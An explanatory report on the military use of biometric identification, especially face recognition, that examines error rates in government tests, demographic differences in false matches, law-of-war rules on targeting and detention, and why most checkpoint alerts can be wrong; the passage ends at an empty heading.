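# Biometric identification in armed conflict: misidentification and legal accountability

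## How a biometric match works and what the law of war asks about a person

In November 2023, Israeli soldiers at a checkpoint in Gaza detained the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha after face-recognition cameras matched him to a list of wanted people. They held him for about two days and, by his account, beat him, then released him and told him that his interrogation had been a mistake.

The cameras identified Abu Toha correctly. *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (Frenkel, 2024) reported from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers that he was on the list because someone in his home town had named him as a Hamas operative, and that his file held no specific intelligence to support this. So a person can be misidentified even when the face recognition works correctly. This section explains what a biometric match establishes and what soldiers must know about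 a person before they attack or detain him.

Biometrics is the automated recognition of people by physical or behavioural characteristics such as face, fingerprints, iris, voice, gait and DNA. Armed forces use it to control entry to bases, trace the makers of roadside bombs, register detainees, identify the dead and sometimes confirm a person's identity before an attack. The United States was the first to use it on a large scale, in Iraq and Afghanistan, and NATO announced its own biometric database in 2020. Biometrics appeals most to armed forces when the enemy wears no uniform. *Know Thy Enemy* (Zwanenburg, 2021) describes an American platoon that stopped an unfamiliar man in an Afghan village in 2012 and ran his fingerprints on a handheld device. He turned out to be the second most wanted Taliban member in southern Afghanistan.

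### From a face to a decision

Biometric matching follows much the same steps for every trait. First, a unit enrols a person by recording their face, fingerprint or iris in a database, along with a name and whatever else the unit knows or believes about them. Later, a camera or scanner captures a new sample. Software finds the face or finger in that image and converts it into a template, a list of numbers designed to be similar for two images of the same person. For faces, a neural network computes the template. The system then scores how similar the new template is to a stored one and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold.

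In *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) says the system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy. A score is meaningful only for the algorithm that produced it. In Grother's example, an algorithm from 2025 scored two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, at 0.4118. This was a strong match, because fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would score as high. An algorithm from 2014 gave the same photographs a higher score, 0.562, but this was a failure because about one in 500 pairs of strangers would score as high.

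Systems differ in how much of the final decision they leave to people. In what Grother calls investigation, the threshold is zero, and the software gives a human reviewer a ranked list of candidates even when the right person is not in the database. In "lights out" identification, the software returns only candidates that score above the threshold, and its output is the final answer. Grother gives an example with eight candidates whose scores run from 3.142 down to 0.016. With no threshold, a reviewer looks at all eight. With a threshold of 3.0, the software returns only the top candidate, so the search would fail if the true match were the runner-up, at 2.998.

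### Two kinds of comparison, two kinds of error

Biometric verification tests a claimed identity through a one-to-one comparison, as when a guard checks a worker's finger against the record for that worker's badge. Biometric identification is a one-to-many search that compares one person with everyone in the database to find out who the person is. Cameras at a checkpoint do this when they search a watchlist, the set of enrolled people whom the operators want to find.

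For a single comparison, the rate that matters is the false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that a system wrongly reports as a match. For a search, it is the false positive identification rate: the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a match. This second rate can be far higher, because every search consists of many comparisons and each is another chance of error. If the comparisons were independent, a database of N people would give

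false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

At a false match rate of one in a million, searching a list of 1,000 people for someone who is not on it would return a false match about 0.1% of the time. With a list of 500,000, it would do so about 39% of the time. Real comparisons are not independent, and some search algorithms adjust their scores for the size of the database, so these figures are only a rough guide. The risk of a false match still rises with the size of the database, and NIST likewise expects identification to become harder.

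The opposite error is a miss, and the miss rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them. NIST measures both rates by searching for some people who have a record and others who have none.

Lowering one error rate raises the other because the scores of genuine pairs (two images of one person) overlap with those of false pairs (images of two different people). The two sets of scores are mostly separate, but blurred images lower some genuine scores, and resemblance between siblings or twins raises some false ones. The threshold falls within this overlap, so raising it rejects more genuine pairs along with more false ones.

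NIST's May 2026 results for one iris algorithm show how much a stricter match threshold can increase the number of enrolled people a search misses. The database held 500,000 people, and each search used a single eye. At a threshold where 1% of searches for people not in the database returned a false match, the algorithm missed 1.2% of enrolled people. When the threshold was tightened to reduce that false match rate to 0.1%, it missed 11.3%. With both eyes, the same change raised misses only from 0.51% to 0.61%, because a second eye adds information that reduces the overlap between the scores of same-person and different-person comparisons. In its guide to the metrics of *IREX 10*, the test series that produced these figures, NIST warns that no single number can fully describe the accuracy of a biometric system.

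Who is harmed by an error depends on what the list is for. A false positive lets a stranger onto a base if the database holds workers with permission to enter, but gets the stranger detained if it is a watchlist. A commander who fears missing a bomber has reason to set a low match threshold, and the people harmed by that choice are mostly civilians with no say in it.

### Accuracy and distance

Iris and fingerprint matching are both very accurate when the person is standing in front of the device. The trade publication Biometric Update reported that the firm Innovatrics reduced its miss rate to 0.05% in a NIST test of searches with index fingers. Prints that someone leaves on an object are much harder to match, and investigators need these prints to trace a bomb to its maker. On one difficult set of such prints, NIST found that an algorithm failed to rank the right print first in 63% of searches,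 and in 59% the right print was not among its top 100 candidates.

Iris scanners fail mostly on people who blinked, moved or looked away, according to NIST. Grother notes that reflections and resolution also make the iris hard to photograph, and that brown eyes need near-infrared light, which in practice means a special camera at fairly short range. US forces have collected irises with handheld devices since 2006, according to an earlier NIST evaluation.

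DNA does not change with age, and people leave it on cigarette ends and in saliva. Zwanenburg cites a description of "rapid DNA" equipment that can extract a profile from such traces in under two hours. After Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, died during a US raid in 2019, a quick analysis matched his remains to a sample from a detention centre where he had been in 2004. But DNA cannot be read from a distance, and two hours is a long time to hold someone at a roadblock. Identical twins also share a DNA profile, though their fingerprints differ.

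A camera can capture a face from a distance, without contact and without the person knowing. Face recognition is also accurate under good conditions. Grother writes that a recent leading algorithm will find an enrolled person essentially every time if the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and the image falls within the capture envelope, which is the range of pose, light, resolution and blur within which face recognition is expected to work. Images from a checkpoint queue can fall within that range, but drone footage often will not, and government tests show that errors grow quickly outside it. Zwanenburg notes that face and gait, the traits best suited to remote use, are also relatively indistinctive, so an army that identifies people from a distance can be less certain of the match. This may change, as the Congressional Research Service's *Biometric Technologies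 and Global Security* (2024) describes Pentagon work on lasers that could identify people at around 200 metres.

### Whom soldiers may attack or detain

No treaty specifically regulates military biometrics, as Zwanenburg (2026) notes in *Legal Issues Arising from the Military Use of AI-Supported Biometrics*, and the European Union's data protection and AI laws mostly don't cover military use. The general law of war, also called international humanitarian law, still applies. Its main sources are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, their two Additional Protocols of 1977 and customary rules, which bind states because states follow them as law. Human rights law, including the right to privacy, continues to apply during war, though states and courts disagree about how far it binds an army abroad.

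The rules depend on the kind of conflict. Fighting between states is an international armed conflict, which triggers the law of war under the Geneva Conventions (Winter, 2020). Occupation does too. A war between a state and an organised armed group, or between such groups, is a non-international conflict, for which there are far fewer treaty rules. Russia's war against Ukraine is international, while the long campaign of US and Afghan government forces against the Taliban insurgency was non-international.

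Additional Protocol I, which contains the most detailed rules on choosing targets, covers international conflicts and binds only the states that joined it. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not joined. Customary law still binds them, including the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take feasible precautions in attack. Zwanenburg (2026) also counts the Protocol's duty of constant care to spare civilians as customary. Lawyers disagree about whether other parts bind states outside the Protocol, such as the duty to review the legality of each new weapon, but Zwanenburg argues that a biometric system is not a weapon unless someone builds it into one.

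| Category | When an enemy may aim an attack at the person | On capture |
|---|---|---|
| Combatant: a member of a state's armed forces in an international conflict, other than medical and religious staff | At any time, unless the person is surrendering, helpless from wounds or already a captive | Prisoner of war; no trial for lawful acts of war |
| Civilian | Never, except while taking a direct part in hostilities | Release, unless there is a criminal charge or a serious security reason for internment |
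| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | Only for as long as the participation lasts | Internment or trial |
| Fighter in an organised armed group, in a non-international conflict | For as long as the person keeps a fighting role, or on a wider view belongs to the group | Detention or trial, without prisoner-of-war status |

An interned civilian is someone whom a party to the conflict detains for security reasons without a criminal charge.

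Most of the disagreement is about the last two rows of the table. Direct participation in hostilities means acts such as shooting at soldiers or laying a mine. In guidance published in 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that a civilian loses protection during the act itself and on the way there and back, then regains it. For armed groups, it proposed a test of "continuous combat function", under which only members whose lasting role is to fight can be attacked at any time, and fundraisers and political staff cannot. Some states, including the United States, apply a broader test based on membership of the group. A narrower test requires an army to know more about a person before it attacks.

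If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 of the Protocol requires an attacker to treat them as one. Zwanenburg (2021) interprets this to mean doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate, so on this reading a small chance of error does not rule out an attack. The duty to verify a target is separate.

### A name is not a status

Hardly any of these categories depends on who a person is. A uniformed soldier is a lawful target whatever his name, and a man laying a mine is one while he lays it, even if his face is in no database. A biometric match supplies a name, and Zwanenburg is clear that the technology cannot identify legal status as such. It can help indirectly when separate information shows, for example, that the person with that name commands an armed group. Biometrics therefore matters most in wars against groups without uniforms. Soldiers in these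 wars use a face to find a name, the name to find a file, and the file to judge the person's role, and each of these steps can go wrong.

A search that finds no match is weak evidence that a person is a civilian, because a system can only find people enrolled in it. A misidentification is not always unlawful, since soldiers who mistake one enemy commander for another may still have attacked a lawful target.

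The law does require identity for its own sake in one area. A state that takes prisoners of war or interns civilians in an international conflict must run an information bureau to keep track of them, and under Article 138 of the Fourth Geneva Convention the details on civilians must be good enough to identify each person exactly. The purpose is to stop people from disappearing. Fingerprints or iris scans can help, although Zwanenburg finds no rule that obliges a state to take them.

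### Where a wrong identification comes from

**A false match** pairs a person with somebody else's record. The best-documented cases come from American policing, where the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine wrongful arrests by March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant and was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant. In Gaza, an Israeli officer told Frenkel that the technology had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. Of the three errors, the false match rate and the false positive identification rate measure only false matches. Better images, a higher threshold or a second trait can reduce them.

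The Israeli officers described **a correct match to a wrong record** in Abu Toha's case. The system identified him correctly, but the allegation attached to his name had no specific basis. Clerical mistakes can do the same damage, for example when a unit stores one man's fingerprints under another man's name. Changing the match threshold does not prevent these errors, and a more accurate algorithm would only have identified Abu Toha more reliably.

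An army can **infer the wrong status from a correct identity** even when every statement in the file is true. A shopkeeper's fingerprint may be on a bomb because he sold the battery. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so a clerk could be accurately listed as a Hamas employee and still be a civilian. The problem grows when an army loosens its criteria. The Lieber Institute's *Military Use of Biometrics Series* (2025) summarises an argument by the legal scholar Emelie Andersin that shifting definitions of a legitimate target enlarge the set of people who count as a "match", which increases the risk of false positives.

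It can be hard for outsiders to tell which error occurred. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Mosab Abu Toha*, a record of his 54-hour detention, quotes the Israeli military as citing intelligence about "interactions between several civilians and terror organizations". If that was the real reason he was detained, the intelligence might have been true, and the mistake would have been to treat contact with Hamas as a sign of membership. The file is not public, so the view that the record was wrong rests on the word of anonymous officers.

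## Error rates of face recognition in government tests

Most published figures on false matches and misses in face recognition come from two government laboratories, NIST in the United States and the National Physical Laboratory in Britain. The best algorithms now make almost no errors on good photographs but many more on poor images. At any threshold, some groups of people get far more false matches than others.

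### How NIST tests algorithms

Developers anywhere can submit an algorithm to NIST free of charge. NIST tests it as a black box on photographs that the developers never see, and publishes the results. Grother points out that this is not a certification. In 2019 NIST described the submissions as prototypes, which developers did not necessarily offer as finished products. An army may be using a different or older version than the one NIST tested, and Grother considers the use of old algorithms a risk in itself. The tests also do not cover the people who operate the software or act on its results.

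The best one-to-many algorithm in NIST's July 2024 report, from the Japanese company NEC, had a miss rate of 0.15%, according to the trade publication ID Tech. In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest round. The photographs in NIST's one-to-many tests include mugshots, webcam pictures and images from visa offices and border posts, so the people in them were usually close to the camera and knew it was there.

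### The capture envelope

Grother claims that searches essentially always succeed inside the capture envelope, except with twins, covered faces and deliberate attacks. His slides put the envelope for head position at about 5 degrees for turning left or right (yaw), 5 degrees for tipping up or down (pitch) and 8 degrees for tilting sideways (roll). Expression and closed eyes also matter.

Recent algorithms often succeed well outside these limits. Grother demonstrated this by enrolling a 2004 portrait of himself among 12 million other people and searching for it with other photographs of himself. Algorithms from around 2023 ranked him first with a high score when he had turned his head 50 or 60 degrees, wore sunglasses or stood in shadow. In the 2026 version, they did so even from a full profile. Three photographs remained difficult. With the first, the algorithms left him out of their top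 50 candidates. With the second, only one algorithm found him, at rank 15. With the third, he ranked first but with a weak score.

This demonstration used one man who was certain to be in the database, so it shows how rarely good software now misses someone but not how often it picks out a stranger. Grother lists very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injury as the main causes of the remaining errors. In 2019 NIST named much the same causes and reported that for at least 5% of images the scores did not separate true matches from false ones.

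### Why poor images also cause false matches

Grother's slides show that a poor-quality image can cause false matches as well as misses. In one example, a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels gets a high similarity score when compared with a larger image of a different person. A standard mugshot has about 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, and the passport images he cites have 640 by 480.

The software turns any image into a template, even one that lacks the detail needed to tell faces apart. The high scores probably occur because such templates partly reflect what poor images have in common. Grother advises keeping anomalous images out of the neural network.

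Turning the head has a similar effect. As the yaw angle grows, more pairs of images of the same person score below the threshold, and more pairs of different people score above it. Raising the threshold would reduce the false matches but increase the misses further.

A threshold that gives one false match per million comparisons on passport photographs will give more on small or sideways faces, which matters for any army that buys software based on its test results. The operator can't see the increase from the match scores, since a false match on a poor image can score as high as a true one.

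### False match rates by country of birth

In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) studied differences between demographic groups by running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were mugshots and photos from visa applications, immigration applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race recorded, so for the other images the researchers used country of birth instead, limiting these to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

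False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. On good application photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for eastern Europeans. Women had higher rates than men, and children and the elderly had higher rates than middle-aged adults. Miss rates differed much less, usually by a factor below 3. Some of the most accurate one-to-many algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

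The researchers used the same threshold for everyone because real camera systems usually cannot adjust it to each person who walks past. Studies that set a separate threshold for each group, so that every group has the same false match rate, hide the differences in that rate that occur under a single threshold.

Grother's June 2026 slides show that the pattern persists. They give results for one recent one-to-one algorithm from Innovatrics, at a single worldwide threshold that nominally gives about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. These are the rates for men aged 20 to 35 when both men in the pair were born in the same country:

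| Country of birth of both men | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| Iraq | about 1 in 6,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The highest rate is about 15 times the lowest, and all six are above the nominal rate. The rate is lower for pairs from distant regions, at around one in a million or less for a man born in Poland and a man born in Ghana. An army searching a list of local men for a local man's face is therefore making the kind of comparison in which the software errs most, and a worldwide average will understate its false matches.

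NIST now also publishes differences in error rates between demographic groups for one-to-many searches. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides updated in December 2025, describes the test. The database holds 727,975 border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 people, and NIST searches it with 858,098 higher-quality photographs from application offices. For one algorithm, the false positive identification rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for eastern European women. For another, no group's rate was more than three times that of eastern European women.

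A small part of the 200-fold gap arises because the database holds about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as eastern European women, which creates more chances of a false match. NIST warns that these rates do not apply to databases with a different mix of people. The test covers people born in eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. Afghanistan counts as South Asia, but no group covers the Arab countries, so the test has no figure for Iraqis or Palestinians.

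Face recognition has clearly become more accurate since 2019, but differences between groups have not clearly shrunk. Some developers had already achieved small differences in 2019, and a buyer in 2025 could still choose an algorithm whose error rates differed 200-fold between groups.

### Why the rates differ

False matches and misses have mostly different causes. NIST's web page *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to the anatomical similarity of faces, and notes that they occur even in pristine images. An algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another, so at a fixed threshold the first group has a higher false match rate. This may be because the developer trained the network on too few faces from that group.

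The 2019 study supports this explanation. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, the reverse of the usual pattern. The developer's country would probably not matter if East Asian faces were simply harder to tell apart. This evidence is indirect because Grother and colleagues did not examine the training data.

Misses, in which the system fails to match two photographs of the same person, depend more on photo quality than false matches do. NIST cites dim light that under-exposes dark skin, bright light that over-exposes fair skin, and cameras that are not adjusted for very tall or short people and so photograph their faces from above or below. A visa office can fix these problems with better photography. In the 2019 data, African Americans had some of the lowest miss rates in mugshots taken with a standardised setup, while people born in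 Africa and the Caribbean had higher miss rates in poorer border photographs.

### The British police database

British police make about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they typically submit an image from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media, and the software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs. The police use version 5.5 of the software, which is made by the company Cognitec. That version dates from 2020, and Cognitec has updated the product several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

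For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers tested this version with photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies that supply actors and extras. They searched a database of about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people, and ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in it and 3,914 for volunteers who were not. The results depend heavily on the threshold:

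| Threshold | Miss rate | False positive identification rate, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

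At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for Black men was 0.4%, so the high rate for Black subjects came almost entirely from women. The rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software still missed more Black subjects (13.1%) than Asian subjects (2.1%).

The Home Office has not said which threshold police use. It reports in its summary that the system finds enrolled people over 99% of the time at the "operational setting", and the laboratory's results suggest that this means a threshold of 0.8 or lower. If police use a threshold below 0.8, the false positive rates are higher than the figures for 0.8.

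British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition technology was biased and ordered a higher match threshold, according to internal documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the order a month later. Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only in late 2025. Police, who gain from extra leads, had therefore set the system's false match rate without the regulator's knowledge. A military unit under pressure to find suspects would have the same incentive to choose a lower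 threshold.

Error rates in real searches may be higher than the laboratory's figures. The laboratory used sharp photographs, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas police often search with CCTV images. The police database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, which gives more chances of a false match. However, trained officers review every result, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

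Who gets searched also affects who gets wrongly matched. With a threshold of 0.7 and equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the wrong top candidates. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match police arrest figures, which include few Black women, their share fell to 9%. An army that scans mostly one population will get most of its false matches from that population, whatever algorithm it uses.

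The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia and planned to test it in operation in early 2026. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, on the same photographs, the new algorithm made no false positives or false negatives at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 (Idemia's scale differs from the old algorithm's). At a looser threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate rose to 5% overall and differed by age. At a much stricter threshold of 7,727, the algorithm missed 7.5% of Black subjects and 2.6% of Asian subjects.

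This is a large improvement, and it shows that group differences can disappear when images are good and the threshold is well chosen. It doesn't prove a zero error rate, because even if all 3,914 searches were independent, a true false positive rate of up to about 1 in 1,300 could produce no errors, and the searches involved only 401 people.

### CCTV and video

The most direct evidence on poor images comes from *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) by Geradts, a forensic scientist at the Netherlands Forensic Institute. He tested one commercial system and seven open-source ones. There are almost no databases of real CCTV images with known identities, so he generated 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups. He rendered each person in a passport photograph, everyday scenes, CCTV stills with faces about 64 or 32 pixels wide, and simulated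 video.

For each type of image, Geradts set a threshold that gave one false match per 1,000 comparisons overall. On passport photographs, the ancestry groups hardly differed. On CCTV stills and video, the false match rate for people of South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean ancestry was double or triple the average, while Europeans were hardly ever falsely matched. The commercial system failed to match 17.1% of same-person pairs on CCTV stills and 44.0% on video. The newest open-source system was the most accurate on stills but had the largest differences between groups on video.

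With its default settings, the commercial system also failed to find a face in 22% of the images, mostly those with small faces. A test that leaves out such images will make the system look much more accurate than it is.

Geradts found that the generator of the synthetic faces drew some groups with less variety than others, which itself created false matches. He had to discard 70% of the generated West African candidates as near-duplicates, against 26% of the northern European ones, and using a second generator roughly halved the measured bias. He checked the results against real photographs, which confirmed the direction of the bias. On one set of real faces, the commercial system's false match rate was 8.7 times as high for Indian faces as for white faces, and about three times as high for Middle Eastern faces.

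The real photographs also give reason to doubt the reassuring result from the synthetic passports. On a fairly clean set of these photographs, false match rates differed between groups by factors of 6 to 19, which is more consistent with NIST's findings on good portraits.

Geradts also tried to reduce the differences without recording anyone's ancestry. He compared each searched face with 600 faces of mixed origin and adjusted its scores for how similar it looked to people in general. On the synthetic video, this cut the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest false match rates from 33-fold to 12-fold, which is still large. With the adjustment, the system also missed fewer enrolled people.

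Error rates at longer distances are harder to assess. Geradts used one set of real surveillance images, taken at 1 to 4.2 metres. That is close range for a checkpoint, so the results are of little use for judging accuracy from a watchtower. NIST ran a separate test of face recognition in video in 2024 and planned to publish the results in 2025. The test did not cover detecting people trying to evade the cameras, or recognition by body or gait.

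### Corsight in a London street

Corsight's Apollo 4 compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time. Corsight also supplies the Israeli military, so the British test of Apollo 4 is some of the best public evidence on a product line that a military uses.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The same 401 volunteers walked past the cameras among the crowd, about ten times each. The researchers ran the video against a list of 180,000 custody photographs. They then scaled the false positive rate down to the smaller lists that police would use, assuming that a list a tenth as long gives a tenth of the false alerts.

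At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 89% of enrolled volunteers as they passed. With a watchlist of 18,000, the expected false positive identification rate was about 1 in 5,700. A test the laboratory published in 2023 found a similar rate for NEC's live system, which Computer Weekly reported as 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. At a threshold of 63, Apollo 4 produced no false alerts and recognised 83% of enrolled volunteers.

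The laboratory found no statistically significant group differences at 55 or 63, but the result at 55 is weak evidence of equality because it rests on seven false alerts from three people. The published rates imply that one Black woman triggered five of the seven. She may resemble someone on the list, or her alerts may reflect a wider pattern that a sample of 60 Black women was too small to confirm.

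At a threshold of 50, the number of false alerts rose to 21, and the published rates imply that 16 of them involved Black women and none involved white volunteers. This difference was statistically significant. For Black women, the expected false alert rate with a list of 18,000 was 0.267%, or about 1 in 375, while British police guidance suggests a limit of 1 in 1,000. The laboratory judged the system "not equitable" at that setting, but acceptable with a list of 1,800. The police summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, lists 50 among the thresholds tested but gives results only for 55 and 63.

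Essex Police set its threshold at 55. In *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force explains that the national Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, advised against going below 50 without exceptional need, and against going above 55 because the system would miss offenders. A separate Cambridge University study found that the system was significantly better at recognising Black men than other groups. According to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, the study also found that the system recognised just over half of the people on the watchlist at a threshold of 55, compared with 89% in the National Physical Laboratory's test. Essex Police notes that both studies found an effect of environmental conditions. In the laboratory's test, recognition ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus.

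The British test supports fairly narrow conclusions about military use. It shows that the software can work well on people walking towards a fixed camera in daylight, but that slightly lowering the threshold can triple the false alerts and concentrate them on one group. An army using similar software at a similar setting should expect the same kind of trade-off.

The test does not provide an error rate for drone footage. The laboratory defined its recognition zone as the space where imaging conditions allow robust recognition, and told volunteers to walk through it without looking down at their phones. All five days were bright and sunny. Drone cameras often capture faces from above, at a few dozen pixels or fewer, and Grother's and Geradts's results suggest that this would increase both kinds of error. The size of the increase for this software is unknown.

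The laboratory also enrolled volunteers from posed photographs taken the same day, whereas a military watchlist may hold old pictures or video frames. It grouped the volunteers as Asian, Black or white, with a small mixed group, and reported no separate results for Arab faces. The test does not show which version or threshold the Israeli military uses.

Neither NIST's demographic tests nor those of the National Physical Laboratory and Geradts used images from drones or from a war. Their error rates are best treated as a lower bound for battlefield use, and only if the algorithm, threshold and watchlist are comparable.

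### Injury and disability

The published group results cover sex, age and ancestry, but not disability. This is a serious gap for armed conflict, because war injures faces and Grother still lists injury among the causes of the remaining errors.

Geneva Academy researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Body Does Not Lie, or Does It?* that designers build scanners and algorithms around a "normal" body. Hand scanners are made for palms of a certain size, and facial cameras for people of a typical height. These systems are therefore more likely to fail to enrol people with a prosthetic limb, a facial difference or a visual impairment, or to match them only with low confidence. In a war, soldiers may treat such a result as suspicious, and aid systems may leave out people they cannot record.

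Greipl gives no error rates, so the size of the problem is unknown. One of her examples, a soldier's scan that misreads an autistic civilian's behaviour, involves software that judges behaviour, not face recognition. Her central point is still plausible, given what NIST says about injury and camera height. She recommends that systems fall back on another biometric trait when one fails, and that armies train soldiers on low-confidence readings from people with disabilities. Both would help anyone whose face the software reads badly, provided soldiers do not treat a failed scan as a reason for suspicion.

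## How many people flagged at a checkpoint are the wrong people

The chance that an alert is correct depends on the software's error rates and on the share of people passing through the checkpoint who are on the watchlist. If that share is very small, most alerts can be wrong even when the software rarely makes mistakes.

In a hypothetical example, 20,000 people pass a checkpoint in one day, and cameras compare each of them with a watchlist that includes 100 of them. The system misses 10% of those 100, so it raises 90 correct alerts. At a false positive identification rate of 0.1%, the other 19,900 people cause about 20 false alerts. At 5.5%, the rate the National Physical Laboratory measured for Black subjects with older British police software at a threshold of 0.80, they cause about 1,095.

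| Listed people who pass | False positive identification rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| 100 | 5.5% | 90 | 1,095 | 7.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 9 | 1,099 | 0.8% |

With the 0.1% rate, the same software goes from being right four times in five to less than one time in three, only because fewer wanted people came through that day. The general formula is

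share of alerts that are correct = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)F]

where p is the share of passers-by who are on the list, m is the miss rate and F is the false positive identification rate. With a 10% miss rate and F at 0.1%, half of the alerts are correct when about one passer-by in 900 is on the list. With F at 5.5%, it takes about one in 17.

An army will rarely know p, since it doesn't know how many wanted people use a road. It could estimate the share of correct alerts from its own stops, but only if soldiers record how each stop ended. A "correct" alert here means only that the name is right. The army's file on that person may still be wrong, as in Abu Toha's case.

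The table's constant 10% miss rate is a simplification. For any one system, lowering the false positive rate from 5.5% to 0.1% requires raising the threshold, which increases misses.

### The length of the watchlist

The table gives the number of listed people who pass, but the list itself may hold thousands of names. With f as the false match rate and N as the number of names, the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − f)^N, gives these results for a list of 2,000, using the rates that Grother gives for pairs of young men born in the same country:

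| False match rate | Country of birth | Chance that an unlisted person triggers an alert | False alerts among 19,900 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 24,000 | Poland | 8% | about 1,600 |
| 1 in 6,000 | Iraq | 28% | about 5,600 |
| 1 in 1,600 | Vietnam | 71% | about 14,200 |

These rates were measured at a threshold set for one-to-one comparisons, and the table shows why an operator can't reuse that threshold for a watchlist. When N × f is well below 1, the false positive identification rate is close to N × f, so a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts. Grother gives the example of a casino looking for 500 known cheats with software set to one false match per million comparisons. With 10,000 visitors a day, the casino gets about five false alerts a day. To keep the false positive identification rate at 0.1% with 2,000 names, the software would need a false match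 rate of one in 2 million.

The formula treats the comparisons as independent, but some people have faces that the software confuses with several others. They will probably set off an alert each time they pass, while most people never do. In the London test of Corsight's software, three people caused all seven false alerts at a threshold of 55. Clustering like this means that fewer people trigger alerts than the formula predicts from an average false match rate, but those who do are stopped repeatedly. The average number of false matches per passer-by is N × f whether or not the comparisons are independent, which gives 1.25 for a false match rate of one in 1,600 and a watchlist of 2,000 names.

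Relatives raise the number of wrong people flagged. A listed man's brothers probably live near him and use the same roads, and tests on strangers do not account for their resemblance to him.

### A list and a crowd of young men from one region

Grother predicts the number of false positives by multiplying the number of searches from each group, the false match rates within and between groups, and the number of people from each group on the list. In his example, a database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is one in 100,000 within the smaller group, one in 10 million within the larger group and zero between them. After 1,000 searches for people from each group, the smaller group has about 200 false positives and the larger group has 8.

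*Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) reports that a system that treats groups equally in one-to-one comparisons may still treat them unequally in searches because of who is on the watchlist, which it calls the "watchlist imbalance effect". If a watchlist is mostly men, men in the crowd will get most of the false alerts.

In an insurgency, the people on the watchlist and many of those at the checkpoint are likely to be young men from the same area, and false matches are most common between such people. At Grother's threshold, a man born in Ghana who was checked against a list of 2,000 young men born in Ghana would trigger a false match about 72% of the time. A man born in Poland would do so about 0.2% of the time or less. A supplier could therefore demonstrate the system on foreign staff with almost no false alerts, even if it would later flag many local people by mistake.

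### What a higher threshold costs

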